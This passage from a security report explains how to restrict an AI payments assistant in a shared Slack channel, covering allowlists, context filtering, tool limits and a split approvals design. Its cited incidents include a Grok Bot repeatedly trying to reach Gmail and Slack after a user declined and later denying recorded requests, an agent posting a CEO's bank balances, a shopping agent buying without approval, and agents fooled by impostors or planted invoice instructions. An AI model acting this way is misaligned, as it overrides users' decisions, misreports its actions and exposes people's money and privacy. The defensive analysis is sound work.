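| Attested labels | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Final harm rose with attested labels in all three software environments, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator trusting attested labels more, even though the advice behind them was no better. Hiding labels helped most consistently. It improved results in 20 of 24 comparisons across eight measures, such as whether the orchestrator noticed a risk, but final harm fell only in OpenClaw and rose slightly in the other two environments.

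The comparison of defences used a single orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, and another language model scored the results, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful. One benefit of attestation was that, in Pi, the orchestrator detected risks more often with attested labels than with ordinary ones.

TrustFork tested subagents, and its labels described kinds of model rather than a person's authority to approve a payment. It therefore gives no reason to hide Ana's identity from the gateway, which needs her account identifier to check that she may approve. However, the assistant may treat a verified name as evidence of more than who wrote a message. If Ana writes that a supplier has changed banks, her verified identity shows that she wrote it, but she may be repeating what a fraudster told her on the phone. Whoever reports the change, the gateway can require someone to confirm the new account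 by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The operator could also leave names out when asking the model whether an invoice matches an order, since the answer doesn't depend on who sent the invoice.

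## Restricting who can reach the assistant, and where it can act

Even with a sound approval step, the assistant in the payments channel reads what people post there and answers anyone who mentions it. An operator can limit who may address the assistant, which channels it reads, where it may post, and which tools it can use in each channel. These limits reduce the number of people and documents that can mislead the assistant, and the damage when it is misled, but they don't make the model any better at telling Ana from Ben.

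Software has to enforce the limits, because a model may not keep to them when merely told to. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes a case at the security company NewCore, where staff used Grok Bot, an assistant from xAI (also called SpaceXAI). One employee turned down the assistant's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and it said it would stop offering them. The next morning it again tried to open connected services, including Gmail and Slack.

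Two assistants made 31 such attempts in five days. NewCore's gateway held each request for a person to approve and rejected it after three minutes without an answer, so none got through. xAI attributed the requests to a background feature, which administrators can now switch off. NewCore has an interest in the result because the gateway is its own, but the block did work where an instruction had failed.

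### Who may address the assistant

OpenClaw's current documentation lists three policies for group messages. Under "open", the gateway ignores its group allowlists and accepts requests from anyone in the group who mentions the assistant. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of setting in their group-chat attacks. The default policy, "allowlist", admits only listed groups and senders, so an empty list blocks everyone. "Disabled" turns group messages off. If the operator hasn't configured a service, OpenClaw applies the allowlist policy to it, even if the general default is more permissive.

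Requiring people to mention the assistant mainly prevents accidental replies. Anyone in the channel can type a mention, and on Discord, Teams and Telegram, replying to one of the assistant's messages always counts as a mention.

Private chats have a separate procedure called pairing. Once someone approves a pairing, OpenClaw adds the sender to a stored list that covers only private chats, so the operator must list them separately for groups. Pairing could have blocked the private channel in which a tester fooled the assistant Ash in *Agents of Chaos*, provided nobody approved the tester's account.

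A sender allowlist stops a stranger from posing as Ana to the assistant or presenting it with a forged approval. Ben has to be on the list because requesting payments is his job, so he can still try both. The list also doesn't stop the bookkeeper from mistaking the assistant's post for Ana's opinion.

Removing someone from the list also doesn't stop work in progress. OpenClaw finishes a request it has already accepted under the rules that applied at the time. So after an account theft, the administrator has to delete the entry and stop any running tasks.

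### Which channels it reads

A permitted sender can bring in other people's words, because OpenClaw's allowlists don't filter what the model reads unless the operator changes the `contextVisibility` setting:

| Setting | What the model receives besides the request |
|---|---|
| `all` (default) | History, threads, quotations and forwarded messages from anyone |
| `allowlist` | The same material, but only from listed senders |
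| `allowlist_quote` | As for `allowlist`, plus a message that the sender explicitly quotes or replies to, whoever wrote it |

The filter covers only the context that the messaging connection supplies, so it doesn't remove text from an invoice or web page that the assistant opens with a tool.

An operator can also keep the assistant out of entire channels. Anthropic's Claude assistant for Slack reads a channel's full history only if a workspace member has added it there, and no configuration lets it read channels shared with another company. But its search can return messages from public channels it hasn't joined. In the 2024 demonstrations, Slack AI retrieved the planted text through search, so channel limits need to cover search too.

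Administrators can check some of this before installation. According to Slack's *Understand app permissions*, anyone approving an app sees a full list of the information it can view and the actions it can take. Some apps request permission to read messages in every channel a user belongs to. With that permission, an assistant that reads the payments channel through Ana's account might also read her private channels about salaries.

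Reading less protects the assistant from forged approvals and imitations of Ana planted elsewhere in the workspace. It doesn't protect against forgeries inside the payments channel or change how people interpret the assistant's posts. The `allowlist` setting can also hide useful warnings. If a colleague who isn't on the list writes that a supplier's bank details look wrong, the assistant won't receive that message with Ben's request.

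### Where it may post

According to its current documentation, OpenClaw automatically posts the model's final answer in group conversations by default. Operators have to choose the setting described earlier, in which only a message tool can post.

Solace's *Slack Connectors*, documentation for connecting agents to Slack, warns that all agents on one connector post as the same bot user. They can post in any channel the bot belongs to and directly message anyone in the workspace. Solace suggests inviting the bot to fewer channels, giving it fewer permissions, or creating separate Slack apps for agents that should post in different places.

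#### A bank report in the company Slack

Private information can leak without an attacker, as a case from October 2026 shows. Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, used two Grok Bot assistants. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts but not move money, and "Chief of Staff" was connected to his company's Slack. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, reports that an employee sent Mac a screenshot of a message in the team's Slack that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance.

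The message appeared under Mac's name: "As me," he wrote in a post quoted in *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026). Other executives could see the report for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which cites the German technology site t3n.

This was an error, and nobody had attacked the assistants or planted any text. Mac said that his agent had handled "an ambiguous instruction badly", and Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names. Heute reports that the finance assistant had no access to Slack but could communicate with the assistant that did. The assistant with Slack access then took the finance assistant's title, "CFO", as a reason to post in the executives' channel. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) adds that the assistants shared one cloud computer, which Cursor's *Work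 with Grok Bot* describes as the product's normal arrangement.

These explanations are compatible, but the exact cause is uncertain. Grok Bot's own account of an error is weak evidence, because in the NewCore case it denied making requests that the company's gateway had recorded.

Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes a permission step that might have prevented the post. The conversation can show an editable draft of a Slack message, and the user reviews the recipients and text before sending or discarding it. It is unclear whether xAI added this step in response to Mac's case.

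Mac had kept his personal and work tools apart, but one assistant could read the balances and the other could post them, so together they could post balances that neither could have posted alone. When deciding what an assistant may read, an operator therefore has to consider every other assistant it can exchange text or share files with.

Read-only access to the bank protected Mac's money but not his privacy. Vogel (2026) argues in *EqualAI CEO* that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send email in its owner's name. Mac's case suggests applying the same rule to a group of connected assistants. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, notes that research on leaks has focused on attacks, although ordinary requests can also expose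 sensitive information.

#### Matching the answer to the audience

Glean, a workplace search service, can post replies that everyone in a Slack thread can see. These replies use only material that is public or that anyone in the organization can search for. A user can ask for a private answer that also includes restricted sources. A rule like this would have kept Mac's balances out of the reply even if the assistant had picked the wrong channel, as long as the balances were marked as restricted in the software.

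The gateway should also identify the destination by its fixed ID, because channel names can be as similar as people's names. For a sensitive report, the operator can specify the destination in the settings so that the model doesn't choose it.

Limiting where the assistant can post reduces the second kind of failure, in which other people misjudge whom it speaks for. If it cannot post where people give approvals, it cannot leave a message there in Ana's name. It can still mistake Ben for Ana, accept a false approval, or mislead people in the channels where it can post.

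### Which tools work in which channel

OpenClaw lets an operator allow or deny tools for a group and make exceptions for particular senders. In one of its Telegram examples, the assistant cannot run commands in groups by default. In one group it also cannot read or write files, but one listed person can have it run commands. An exception can identify a sender by account ID, username or display name. Only the account ID is suitable for payments, for the reasons OpenClaw's old allowlists showed.

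These exceptions have a weakness in a shared channel, because OpenClaw selects tools according to who made the current request, even when the model's input includes other people's words. Suppose only Ana can use the payment tool, and she asks the assistant to summarize the morning's messages. The model then has access to Ana's tools while it reads Ben's posts and the supplier's invoice. It is safer to turn the payment tool off for the entire channel, including for Ana.

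OpenClaw also limits how the assistant can delegate work. When a group or sender has restricted tools, the assistant can create only hidden helpers of the same agent, which inherit the restrictions. It can't pass the work to another agent. Mac's report seems to have reached Slack through roughly that kind of handoff.

With Anthropic's Slack assistant, by contrast, everyone in a channel gets the same access to a service that an administrator attaches to it, so the assistant can summarize a document that the person asking couldn't open. Adding Ben to such a channel gives him access to everything the service can reach. Before using a service that belongs to one user, the assistant asks the owner in a prompt that only she can see, and it never uses that service for someone else's request.

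In a channel without the payment tool, the model cannot send money, but restricting tools doesn't correct any of the three misjudgments. The model can still mistake Ben for Ana, or wrongly infer that she has agreed. It can then write "Ana has approved this", and the bookkeeper can pay by hand after reading it.

### Rules enforced on one path only

A restriction can be configured correctly and still fail if some features don't check it. OpenClaw had an allowlist for Discord's group direct messages, which are private conversations among several people outside a server. According to PT Security's *PT-2026-32320* (2026), slash commands and their autocomplete suggestions did not check this list, so people could use commands in conversations where the operator had not permitted the assistant.

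The flaw was minor because only people who already had permission to use OpenClaw on Discord could exploit it. PT Security rates it 5.4 out of 10 on the older severity scale, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31* rates it 2.3 on the newer one. Still, the affected versions included 2026.3.28, the release that had just added the missing check to the typed `/approve` command. The developers fixed the new flaw in 2026.3.31.

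A related fault appeared in July in OpenClaw's connection to the messaging service QQ. According to GitLab's *GHSA-77pv-3w4q-vrj5* (2026), the software could run a slash command before checking whether the sender was on the allowlist.

Shopping assistants can have similar gaps. In another case from Mint's story, a customer asked an assistant from the startup Instinct to suggest some swimsuits. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the assistant bought a bikini anyway. By her account, the approval step covered credit cards, but this purchase used store credit.

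The earlier advice about approval commands also applies to channels, but here the operator should run the tests from a place where the assistant should refuse. The tests should include mentions and file uploads.

### What separate sessions keep apart

A session is the conversation history that the gateway gives the model. OpenClaw keeps a separate session for each group by default, so a balance that Ana asks about in a private chat won't be in the history when Ben asks a question in the payments channel. Private chats normally share one main session, though, so if several people message the assistant privately, the operator has to turn on a separate session for each sender.

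Separate sessions can still share files. OpenClaw describes its usual arrangement as one "brain" with a shared workspace and memory. If the assistant saves Ana's balance in a memory file, another session with access to that file could later read the balance. The operator can run group sessions in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with either no access to the workspace or read-only access to a single folder.

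Separating sessions also keeps warnings from carrying over. Ash refused a false owner in one channel, then obeyed him in a new one. Sharing all the history would bring back the leaks. It would be better for the gateway to keep a short list of warnings outside the sessions, such as "this account has claimed to be Ana", and check it wherever the account appears. The list would contain identifiers and refusals but none of the private conversation.

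### What still gets into a closed channel

A channel with five trusted members can contain text from hundreds of outsiders. For example, Ben might upload a supplier's invoice, Ana might paste a link, and an accounting program might post the description from a bank transfer. The outsiders don't need accounts, and an allowlist of senders will let their text through because Ben, Ana or the program posted it.

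Messages from trusted members can also be dangerous. Ben may forward a supplier's message without reading it, or a thief may take over his account. Closing the channel to outsiders may even make people less careful about what they ask the assistant to open.

A smaller channel also has fewer people to notice a mistake. Mac found out about his bank report because an employee saw it and told him. Vogel cites the security company Manifold's record of 59 incidents with AI agents, which took a median of 70 days to discover. Security controls detected only 11 of them. The record isn't limited to shared channels, but it suggests that a company should not rely on its software alone to detect incidents.

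### The payments channel in three places

The original payments channel combines requests, discussion, approvals and the payment tool. An operator could divide it as follows.

**Requests.** Only Ben and four other people may address the assistant here. It reads the request and the attached invoice. Its only tool creates a pending request with a payee, an amount and an invoice number, so the assistant cannot make payments.

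**Discussion.** Everyone on the team can ask questions, and the assistant answers under its own name. It can search past invoices but cannot create or change a request.

In the **approvals** channel, the gateway posts the stored details, and Ana or her deputy decides whether to approve. The model neither reads nor posts in this channel. The gateway uses a separate Slack app whose token the assistant cannot access. If someone adds the assistant to the channel by mistake, the gateway ignores the invitation. After a valid approval, the gateway makes the payment itself.

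Some notation makes the comparison with the original easier. Let $R(c)$ be the set of people and other sources whose text can reach the model in place $c$, and let $T(c)$ be the tools it can use there. The sources that could influence its use of a tool $k$ are

$$X(k) = \bigcup_{c\,:\,k \in T(c)} R(c).$$

Suppose the original channel has 12 members and one accounting program, and 40 suppliers send invoices. All 53 sources can put text in front of a model that has the payment tool, so $X(\text{pay})$ contains 53 sources. In the new arrangement, the model has no payment tool anywhere, so $X(\text{pay})$ is empty. But the five requesters and 40 suppliers can still influence the tool that creates requests, so the number of sources that can affect what Ana is asked to approve falls only from 53 to 45.

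The count is correct only if the places are separate. If the assistant in the discussion channel can write to a memory file that the assistant in the requests channel reads, everyone in the discussion channel belongs in $R(\text{requests})$ too.

| What happens | Original channel | Three places |
|---|---|---|
| Ben copies Ana's display name | The assistant may pay | Ben gets a pending request at most |
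| Ben claims that Ana has agreed | The assistant may pay | Ana still has to decide |
| An invoice contains planted instructions | The assistant may pay | The request may contain the wrong account, and Ana may miss it |
| The assistant writes that Ana has approved | The bookkeeper may pay by hand | The same, if the bookkeeper relies on the discussion |
| A thief uses Ana's signed-in account | The assistant may pay | The thief can approve, unless approval needs another device or key |

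Much of this improvement comes from the approval step, which the company could also add to the original channel. The main benefits of the separate approvals channel are that the assistant can't post beside the approval button and Ana has fewer distractions.

Ana also no longer sees the discussion around the request, including any objections. The operator can give everyone in the discussion channel a command that puts a numbered request on hold. A false hold only delays the request, so the gateway can let far more people place holds than give approvals. It should show Ana who placed the hold and why, and only an approver should be able to lift it.

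Three channels take more work to maintain than one, and staff may avoid them if they are slow. For example, Ben may send Ana a private message asking her to pay an urgent invoice from her own banking app. If she does, none of the company's restrictions will apply.
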